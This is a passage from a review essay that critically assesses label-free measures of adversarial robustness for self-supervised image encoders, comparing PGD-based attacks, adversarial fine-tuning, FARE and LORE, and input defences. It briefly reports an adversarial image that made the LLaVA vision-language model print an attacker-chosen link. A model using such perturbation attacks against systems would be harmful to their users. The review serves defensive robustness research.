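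The problem is worse for overlap risk, since ten steps move a value by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The relative quantiles give a rough idea of the risk under a longer attack, because overlap is certain once both are below one half. After 50 steps, the highest median among the nine standard encoders is AMDIM's 44.3%, so a typical pair would overlap in all nine. AMDIM's overlap risk of 34.3% was measured with the short attack and could be higher within the same budget.

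A tester can avoid the problem by making the number of steps times the step size at least twice the budget. For 50 steps at a budget of 0.10, that means a step size of at least 0.004. Petrov and Kwiatkowska used 0.01 to make the altered cat and dog images they print as examples.

It would also help to score the random start alone, with no steps. In the five-step attacks, the steps move each value by at most 0.005, while the random start can move it by 0.05. Some of the damage in the last column of the table may therefore come from ordinary noise.

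### Fine-tuning on attacked pictures

To make an encoder more robust, Petrov and Kwiatkowska resumed its original training for ten more passes through ImageNet, without labels, and added attacked pictures. For MOCOv2, each round of training works as follows:

1. The program makes two altered copies of every picture in a batch, as in ordinary MOCOv2 training.
2. It attacks one of the two copies.
3. It computes the contrastive loss for both the clean and the attacked version of that copy, with the other copy as the partner in each case.
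4. It adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss, so that the attacked version also gets a representation close to its partner's.

The three variants differ in the attack they use. Two use U-PGD, one untargeted and one targeted at another picture in the batch. The batch-loss variant increases MOCOv2's contrastive loss for the whole batch. Petrov and Kwiatkowska used four consumer graphics cards, so they cut the batch size from 256 to 192. They kept MOCOv2's other settings, but for MOCOv3 they also raised the learning rate tenfold.

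The next table gives the results, with the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet in the first column of figures.

| Encoder | Probe accuracy | Overlap risk | Breakaway risk | Nearest neighbour accuracy | Relative quantile, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOCOv2 | 67.4% | 91.8% | 0.254% | 0% | 20.5% |
| – targeted | 60.2% | 0% | 0.049% | 17.0% | 62.8% |
| – untargeted | 59.9% | 0% | 0.001% | 35.6% | 64.8% |
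| – batch-loss | 57.2% | 0% | 0.000% | 64.4% | 71.6% |
| MOCOv3 | 68.6% | 62.8% | 0.230% | 0% | 20.3% |
| – targeted | 67.9% | 9.6% | 0.406% | 0% | 31.3% |
| – untargeted | 66.5% | 5.7% | 0.401% | 0% | 30.6% |
| – batch-loss | 65.3% | 4.4% | 0.285% | 0% | 26.2% |

Fine-tuning makes MOCOv2 much more robust, even against longer attacks. After 50 steps, a targeted attack covers 28% to 37% of the distance to its target, compared with almost 80% before fine-tuning. The batch-loss variant is the most robust and the least accurate of the three.

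Petrov and Kwiatkowska also say that the worst fine-tuned MOCOv2 beats the best standard encoder on every label-free measure. This is not true of breakaway risk, which is 0.049% for the targeted variant and 0.039% for SimCLR, though the gap is small and they give no margin of error. The targeted variant also leaves the original as the nearest neighbour for 17% of pictures, against 0.1% for SimCLR. Its damage must therefore be concentrated in fewer pictures, each with more others closer to it than its original is, but the average doesn't show this.

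The fine-tuned encoders also did better by cosine similarity, so it is unlikely that their whole gain came from being fine-tuned and tested with the same measure, Euclidean distance. After 50 untargeted steps at a budget of 0.05, the median cosine similarity between an attacked picture and its original was 0.15 for MOCOv2 and 0.52 to 0.72 for the fine-tuned versions.

Raw cosine similarity is a poor way to compare unrelated encoders, though. Nonsem scores 0.73 on the same test, higher than any fine-tuned MOCOv2, but after five steps towards a random other picture, the similarity to that picture is 0.98. Nonsem seems to give all pictures representations that point in nearly the same direction, so a high similarity to the original is weak evidence of robustness.

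Fine-tuning also made MOCOv2 less dependent on fine detail. When Petrov and Kwiatkowska removed high-frequency detail, such as fine texture, from the pictures, probe accuracy fell by 5.2 points for MOCOv2 and by less than 2 points for the fine-tuned versions. They suggest that fine-tuning on attacked pictures makes an encoder rely on coarser, more stable features. They may be right, but a small drop doesn't by itself show that an encoder is robust, since Nonsem loses only 2.4 points and has the highest overlap risk of all.

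### The mixed result for MOCOv3

Fine-tuning reduced MOCOv3's accuracy much less, by between 0.7 and 3.3 points. The study's appendix gives a lower figure of 0.2 because it uses a more lenient measure, which counts a picture as correct if the right class is among the probe's top five predictions. Overlap risk fell from 62.8% to between 4% and 10%, but breakaway risk rose in all three variants, and nearest neighbour accuracy stayed at zero.

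The number of steps probably explains much of this disagreement. After ten untargeted steps at a budget of 0.05, the fine-tuned versions have universal quantiles of 36.0%, 4.9% and 0.5%, far better than the original's 99.0%. After thirty steps, all three fine-tuned versions are above 96%. The overlap test stops at ten steps, when the fine-tuned encoders still hold up well, whereas the breakaway test runs to 25. After 50 steps, their relative quantiles are 26% to 31%, so a typical pair would overlap in these encoders too.

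This does not explain why breakaway risk rose above the original's. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the learning rate may still have been too low, and point to the small loss of accuracy as a sign of weak training. Weak training could explain a small improvement, but a deterioration is harder to explain that way. They leave open whether transformers respond differently to this kind of fine-tuning.

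Fine-tuning gave more favourable results under center smoothing. Using 200 images and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, Petrov and Kwiatkowska found that the fine-tuned versions of both encoders had better certified radii than the originals. Their plot captions list PASS as the source of the images, but their appendix lists the ImageNet test set, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code. Fine-tuned MOCOv3 can have both a better guarantee and a higher breakaway risk because the guarantee applies to the smoothed encoder and to much smaller changes.

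### Training objective or architecture

Petrov and Kwiatkowska argue that an encoder's training objective, rather than its architecture, determines its robustness. They point out that MAE does much better than MOCOv3 on most scores, although both are transformers, and that the ResNet-50 encoders also vary widely.

This shows that architecture alone does not determine how robust an encoder is. Architecture may still matter, but none of the study's comparisons changes it while keeping the objective fixed. MAE and MOCOv3 also differ in size, since the MAE tested is a "Large" transformer and the MOCOv3 is a "Small" one.

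Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, came closer to the comparison needed for the argument. They studied two training methods, MOCOv3 and DINO (which trains one copy of a network to match another copy's output). For each method, they tested a ResNet-50, a transformer of comparable size and a transformer about four times as large. They measured how much of its ImageNet accuracy a linear probe lost, averaged over 34 attacks.

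With DINO, the ResNet-50 lost 55% of its accuracy, the comparable transformer 46% and the larger one 42%. With MOCOv3, the losses were 46%, 61% and 51% respectively. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that the effect of architecture depends on the objective.

The evidence is stronger for DINO than for MOCOv3. Nearly half of the 34 attacks are universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every picture, and Çağatan and colleagues had to adapt some of them from convolutional networks to transformers. In the full results from their *Supplementary Material* (2025), one universal attack leaves all four transformers with an accuracy of exactly 0.10%, the rate for random guessing among 1,000 classes, while both ResNet-50 encoders keep more than 67%. That looks more like a technical fault than a real difference in robustness.

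Attacks that compute a separate change for each picture, as U-PGD does, are the better comparison. Under these attacks, DINO's loss of labelled accuracy is 64% with ResNet-50 and 51% with the comparable transformer. MOCOv3's loss is 54% with ResNet-50, 58% with the comparable transformer and 54% with the larger one. So architecture makes a clear difference for DINO and little for MOCOv3. Nobody has shown that overlap or breakaway risk would follow the same pattern.

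Çağatan and colleagues also support the other half of the argument, that training matters a great deal. They compared three generations of MoCo, all on ResNet-50, and the average loss fell from 71% for the first to 52% for MOCOv2 and 46% for MOCOv3. They attribute the improvement mainly to the small extra networks used during training. MOCOv3's poor label-free scores may therefore come partly from pairing its training method with a small transformer, and a label-free test of the ResNet-50 version would help to settle that.

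## Whether label-free scores predict the safety of systems built on an encoder

A label-free score helps a firm that builds on an encoder only if encoders with better scores lead to fewer wrong answers from the firm's product under attack. Petrov and Kwiatkowska ran two relevant checks with labels. Fine-tuned MOCOv2 did better than the original in both, at least against short attacks. Across the nine standard encoders, though, the scores poorly predict which one an attacker can exploit.

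### Certified accuracy

The first check uses randomized smoothing, which gives a classifier a guarantee much as center smoothing gives one to an encoder. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, no change to the picture with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

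can alter it. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a probability of 84% gives a radius of about 0.25, and 99% gives 0.58. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier gets right and for which $R$ is at least that large.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained a linear probe on noisy ImageNet pictures for each encoder, then tested it on 200 pictures with 100,000 noisy copies of each. At a radius of 0.935, fine-tuned MOCOv2 had three times the certified accuracy of the original. The average certified radius of correctly classified pictures rose from 0.56 to between 0.73 and 0.78.

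The factor of three was measured at a radius of 0.935, close to the maximum of about 0.95 that the method can certify with these settings. A picture reaches 0.935 only if no more than about one of its 100,000 noisy copies gets a different answer. The fine-tuned versions also did better at smaller radii, which is stronger evidence than one ratio from 200 pictures. But like center smoothing, the method covers only changes far smaller than those the attacks make. A change of length 0.935 spread evenly over a picture alters each colour value by about 0.6 of a level on the 0 to 255 scale.

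### Impersonation after fine-tuning

The second check is the cat and dog attack, which uses the encoder but not the classifier. Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured how often cats passed as dogs and dogs as cats, and averaged the two rates.

| Encoder | 3 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOCOv2 | 34.2% | 62.8% | 76.4% |
| – targeted | 18.9% | 60.1% | 76.2% |
| – untargeted | 15.7% | 56.3% | 71.8% |
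| – batch-loss | 15.2% | 54.6% | 71.9% |
| MOCOv3 | 21.0% | 52.4% | 90.2% |
| – targeted | 38.3% | 77.5% | 95.6% |
| – untargeted | 29.7% | 75.1% | 95.4% |
| – batch-loss | 22.7% | 76.0% | 95.4% |

According to the study's abstract, impersonation decreases twofold for MOCOv2. This is true after three attack steps, but most of the benefit is gone by the tenth. An attacker with a copy of the encoder has no reason to stop at three steps, so the 50-step figures matter more to a firm.

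Petrov and Kwiatkowska offer two explanations for the weak result at 50 steps. First, they say the attack has to change the picture in more meaningful ways to fool a fine-tuned MOCOv2, sometimes adding features of the target animal, and a human auditor could notice this. They print examples but did not test whether people notice, and many systems have no auditor. Second, they fine-tuned for only ten passes, and they expect that adversarial training for the full 200 would reduce impersonation further.

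For MOCOv3, fine-tuning made impersonation easier at every length of attack, although it improved overlap risk, relative quantiles and certified accuracy. The changes to the pictures did not become more meaningful either. Petrov and Kwiatkowska offer the same possible explanations as for the rise in breakaway risk. A firm that chose the fine-tuned MOCOv3 for its lower overlap risk would therefore have a system more vulnerable to impersonation.

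The label-free tests may also have used much weaker attacks than the impersonation test did. Petrov and Kwiatkowska do not state the settings behind the impersonation rates, but the step size seems more likely to be the 0.01 used in their printed examples than the 0.001 used in the label-free tests, since three steps of 0.001 would change a colour value by less than one grey level. If so, three impersonation steps can change a value as much as 30 steps in the label-free tests, and no label-free score was measured under an attack as strong as the 50-step impersonation.

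### The ranking of the standard encoders

Comparing an encoder with its own fine-tuned version is a fairly easy test for a score. Someone choosing which encoder to download needs the score to rank unrelated encoders correctly. Relative quantile is the natural score to try because it measures how close an attack gets to its target, and impersonation succeeds by getting close to a target. A higher relative quantile and a lower impersonation rate are better.

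| Encoder | Relative quantile, 5 steps | Impersonation, 3 steps | Relative quantile, 50 steps | Impersonation, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with labels | 66.4% | 41.5% | 27.4% | 89.9% |
| PixPro | 80.5% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 86.7% |
| AMDIM | 80.8% | 23.2% | 44.3% | 91.0% |
| SimCLR | 75.0% | 40.0% | 36.4% | 88.6% |
| SimSiam | 73.3% | 21.0% | 28.1% | 80.6% |
| Nonsem | 61.5% | 48.7% | 22.2% | 85.6% |
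| MOCOv2 | 65.6% | 34.2% | 20.5% | 76.4% |
| MAE | 80.6% | 12.5% | 33.7% | 83.9% |
| MOCOv3 | 72.0% | 21.0% | 20.3% | 90.2% |

After 50 steps, AMDIM has the best relative quantile but the worst impersonation rate, and MOCOv2 has the best impersonation rate but the second-worst relative quantile. Petrov and Kwiatkowska describe MAE as the most robust to impersonation. This is right for 3 and 10 steps, but MOCOv2 and SimSiam both do better at 50.

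Petrov and Kwiatkowska do not report a rank correlation, but their figures allow one to be calculated. It is 1 if the score orders the encoders exactly by their resistance to impersonation, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For 5-step relative quantiles at a budget of 0.05 and 3-step impersonation, the correlation is about 0.44. With 50 steps for both, it is about −0.27. If impersonation did use the larger step size, the most comparable pair is the 30-step score and 3-step impersonation, with a correlation of about 0.15. Overlap risk does somewhat better, with a correlation of about 0.59 for 10-step impersonation.

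With only nine encoders, none of these correlations is distinguishable from chance, because two unrelated rankings of nine items would give a correlation beyond 0.7 in one direction or the other about one time in twenty. The scores were also computed on PASS images, while the impersonation rates were measured on cats and dogs. Each encoder was tested only on the cats and dogs that its own probe had classified correctly. The correlations therefore can't prove that the scores fail to predict impersonation, but the study also doesn't provide the positive evidence that a user would need to rely on the scores.

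### The "stronger requirement" argument

Petrov and Kwiatkowska argue that label-free robustness is a stronger requirement than classifier robustness, because an intermediate state of the system must be stable as well as its final answer. If they are right, a good label-free result should be reassuring about any classifier built on the encoder.

The argument works if the representation barely moves in absolute terms. A linear classifier that separates two classes computes $w \cdot r + b$ from a representation $r$ and answers according to the sign. The distance from $r$ to the boundary is

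$$\frac{|w \cdot r + b|}{\|w\|_2}$$

and no movement shorter than this can change the answer. So if a tester could prove that no permitted change to a picture moves its representation by more than 0.1, every linear classifier with its boundary more than 0.1 away would be safe on that picture.

The study's scores compare how far an attack moves a representation with the spread of the data, but a classifier's boundary can lie much closer to a representation than other representations do. Suppose that two representations are typically 10 apart and an attack moves one of them by 1. Hardly any pairs are that close together, so the universal quantile is near zero, which is an excellent score. But if the boundary is 0.5 away and the attack moves the representation straight towards it, the classifier gives the wrong answer.

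The relative quantile can also be high when an attack fools the classifier. Suppose the representations of a cat and a dog differ by 3 in the one direction that the classifier uses and by 9.5 in directions that it ignores, so they are about 10 apart. An attack on the cat image that removes the whole difference of 3 leaves them 9.5 apart. The classifier now labels the cat a dog, but the relative quantile is 95%, which suggests that the attack almost completely failed.

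Something like this may be happening with MOCOv2. After 30 untargeted steps at a budget of 0.10, the batch-loss version has a universal quantile of only 0.4%, yet 15% of impersonation attempts against the same encoder succeed after three steps. Pictures of cats and dogs may lie closer together than random pictures from PASS. If so, a reference set of pets would have given a worse score.

An encoder's publisher can't fix this by reporting absolute distances, because the distance that matters depends on a classifier that doesn't exist yet. A firm that has trained its classifier can measure how far its pictures lie from the decision boundary, but by then it has labels and can test the whole system by attacking it directly.

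### Attacking the representation or the classifier

Later researchers have tested the same idea on larger models, using their own measures and mostly without citing Petrov and Kwiatkowska. The clearest example of the gap is in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, by Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned a DINO transformer on ImageNet without labels using DeACL, a method that keeps the representations of clean pictures close to the original encoder's and pulls those of attacked pictures towards the clean ones. They then trained linear layers for several tasks and attacked each system in two ways, with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03). One attack, like untargeted U-PGD, pushed the representation as far as possible from that of the clean picture. The other used the trained layer and maximised the error of the final answer.

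On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the fine-tuned system classified 91% of clean pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 73% under the representation attack, compared with 1% for the original DINO, and to 2% under the attack on the classifier. The pattern was the same when the task was to label every pixel of a street scene. Overlap with the correct regions scored 0.36 on clean pictures, 0.31 under the representation attack and 0.03 under the attack on the task.

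A tester who used only the representation attack would have called this encoder fairly robust. The attack on the classifier assumes more access than the impersonation scenario, in which the classifier is secret. But keeping the classifier secret gives little protection if an attacker can train a similar one, and CIFAR10's labels are public.

Kowalczuk and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the fine-tuning images and the test images is the cause. On STL10, whose images come from ImageNet, fine-tuning raised accuracy under the classifier attack from zero to 23%.

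### Fine-tuning CLIP by representation distance

Fine-tuning without labels has had more success with CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar representations. Several systems that answer questions about pictures pass CLIP's output to a language model. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced a method called FARE, which makes this loss small:

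$$L(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder being trained and $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is a frozen copy of the original CLIP. For each picture $x$, ten PGD steps search for the altered version $z$ whose representation is furthest from the original CLIP's representation of $x$, and training then reduces that distance. Because the target is the original representation, the new encoder can replace CLIP in an existing product without retraining the language model. Fine-tuning takes two passes through ImageNet, which is about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

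FARE uses absolute distance, and Schlarmann and colleagues prove why that helps. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its representation with those of short texts such as "A photo of a cat", using cosine similarity. If two picture representations $u$ and $v$ are a distance $\|u - v\|_2$ apart, their similarities to any text differ by at most

$$\frac{2\,\|u - v\|_2}{\max(\|u\|_2, \|v\|_2)}$$

They state this bound for the original and fine-tuned encoders' representations of the same picture, but it holds for any two vectors, including a clean and an attacked representation. If the longer vector has length 10 and the two are 0.5 apart, no similarity changes by more than 0.1, so a class that leads all others by more than 0.2 stays in the lead.

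The gains carry over to complete systems. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA, which combines CLIP with a language model, by altering pictures to directly degrade its answers. With the original CLIP, LLaVA scored 74.5% on a standard set of picture questions and 0% under attack at a budget of 4/255. With the encoder fine-tuned with FARE at that budget, it scored 68.3% on unaltered pictures and 30.5% under attack. With TeCoA, an earlier method that fine-tunes with labels, it scored 63.2% on unaltered pictures and 31.7% under attack. In one example, an altered street photograph made LLaVA print a web link of the attacker's choice, but with the FARE encoder it described the street.

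FARE's main cost is accuracy on clean pictures, and Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, tried to reduce it. They keep FARE's loss and add a limit on how far the representation of a clean picture may drift:

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2 \leq \rho\,\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

A small extra network learns how heavily to penalise violations for each picture, and the tester chooses $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$, a clean representation may drift by up to 32% of its length, so the limit is loose. It still helps, partly because it stops the encoder from losing much of its existing capabilities early in training.

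Khodabandeh and colleagues compared the methods on 13 datasets that the encoder had not trained on. On average, the original CLIP classified 64.0% of clean pictures correctly and none under an attack of 1/255. FARE at a training budget of 4/255 scored 44.7% on clean pictures and 37.2% under attack, and LORE scored 50.2% and 42.2%. Methods that use labels also lose clean accuracy as they gain robustness. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* cites results for one such method, Gen-AF, which raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%.

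These results look much better than Kowalczuk and colleagues' 2%, and the size of the attack probably explains part of the difference. Khodabandeh and colleagues also applied FARE to a small version of DINOv2, DINO's successor, with a training budget of 4/255. The model's ImageNet accuracy was 30.7% under an attack of 4/255 and 2.9% under one of 8/255. Petrov and Kwiatkowska used even larger budgets, roughly 13/255 and 26/255. A claim that an encoder is robust therefore means little unless it states the attack budget.

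### Attacks on unprotected foundation models

For encoders without such protection, a large movement in the representation is a reliable sign that systems built on the encoder are at risk. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) attacked DINOv2 without using any downstream model. They minimised the cosine similarity between the attacked and original representations. They first subtracted the average representation, because some encoders give all pictures vectors that point in a similar direction, as Nonsem seems to.

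For the small DINOv2, the strongest version of this attack reduced classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and a segmentation score from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack designed for segmentation reduced the segmentation score to 9.2 but left classification accuracy at 40.6%. So an attacker who doesn't know the task can do almost as much damage to it as one who does, and more damage to other tasks.

The impersonation scenario assumes that a firm does not train the encoder further. Pulfer and colleagues also tested what happens when it does. They made the altered pictures with the public DINOv2 and tested them on adapted versions. Accuracy under attack was 10.4% after LoRA, a common method that trains only small additions to a network, and 92.4% after further training of the whole network. Firms that use LoRA therefore keep most of the public encoder's weakness, at least to this attack.

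Other parts of a system can matter as much as the encoder. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, left DINOv2 unchanged and altered the pictures before they reached it. They reduced each colour to three levels, spread the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels and blurred the result. At a budget of 3/255, an ordinary PGD attack cut the undefended system's accuracy from 94.9% to 0%. With the defence, accuracy was 90.8% on clean pictures, 89.0% under the same attack and 77.3% under the strongest attack they tried, in which the attacker knew about the defence.

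That last figure may overstate how well the defence works. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacker had to approximate one, and Athalye and colleagues broke several defences of this type with better approximations. Still, a label-free score for DINOv2 alone would be the same with and without the defence, though the two systems behave very differently under the attacks tested.

### Label-free measures beyond adversarial attacks

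Two studies from late 2026 compare label-free measures with labels or known answers in other settings. Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, tested four frozen encoders on chest X-rays. They trained a small network on top of each encoder to detect 14 diseases, then applied two attacks that need no gradients, noise, and changes in brightness and contrast. For each perturbation, they recorded the cosine similarity between the perturbed and clean representations, and the AUROC, a measure of diagnostic accuracy that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

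Similarity and AUROC sometimes fell together. Under strong noise, similarity for the I-JEPA encoder dropped to 0.33 and its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.54. When brightness changed, two of the encoders had their lowest similarity on the darkest pictures, at 0.3 times normal brightness, but their lowest AUROC on the brightest, at 2.2 times. Mansur and colleagues call the darkest setting the mildest, which is odd because it removes 70% of a picture's brightness. A large drop in similarity there is not surprising. The mismatch with AUROC remains, but the systems were already weak on clean pictures, with AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.65, and the test used 1,000 pictures, which leaves little room to measure damage.

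Retraining the small networks on labeled pictures, both clean and altered, raised similarity above 0.97 in nearly every case but did not always improve diagnosis. For the encoder RadJEPA, AUROC under the strongest brightening was 0.53 both before and after retraining.

In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) studied how to monitor training, without using any attacks. Kakati generated synthetic images from three known quantities, so a simple linear model could be used at any time to measure how well an encoder's output revealed them. In nine of ten training runs with the default settings, the encoder learned the quantities and then abruptly lost part of this information, while the training loss kept falling and most of the eleven label-free signals tracked kept improving. Even the best combination of signal and alarm method, chosen with hindsight, detected only 9 of 26 declines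 within ten passes of their start.

The same risk applies to robustness scores. If an encoder stops distinguishing tabbies from ginger cats, an attacker has one less distinction to exploit, and a label-free score may improve as a result. Fine-tuned MOCOv2 had better scores and lower probe accuracy, but nobody has checked which distinctions it lost. The declines Kakati reported come from small encoders and a single image generator, and a masked autoencoder trained on the same images showed no decline.
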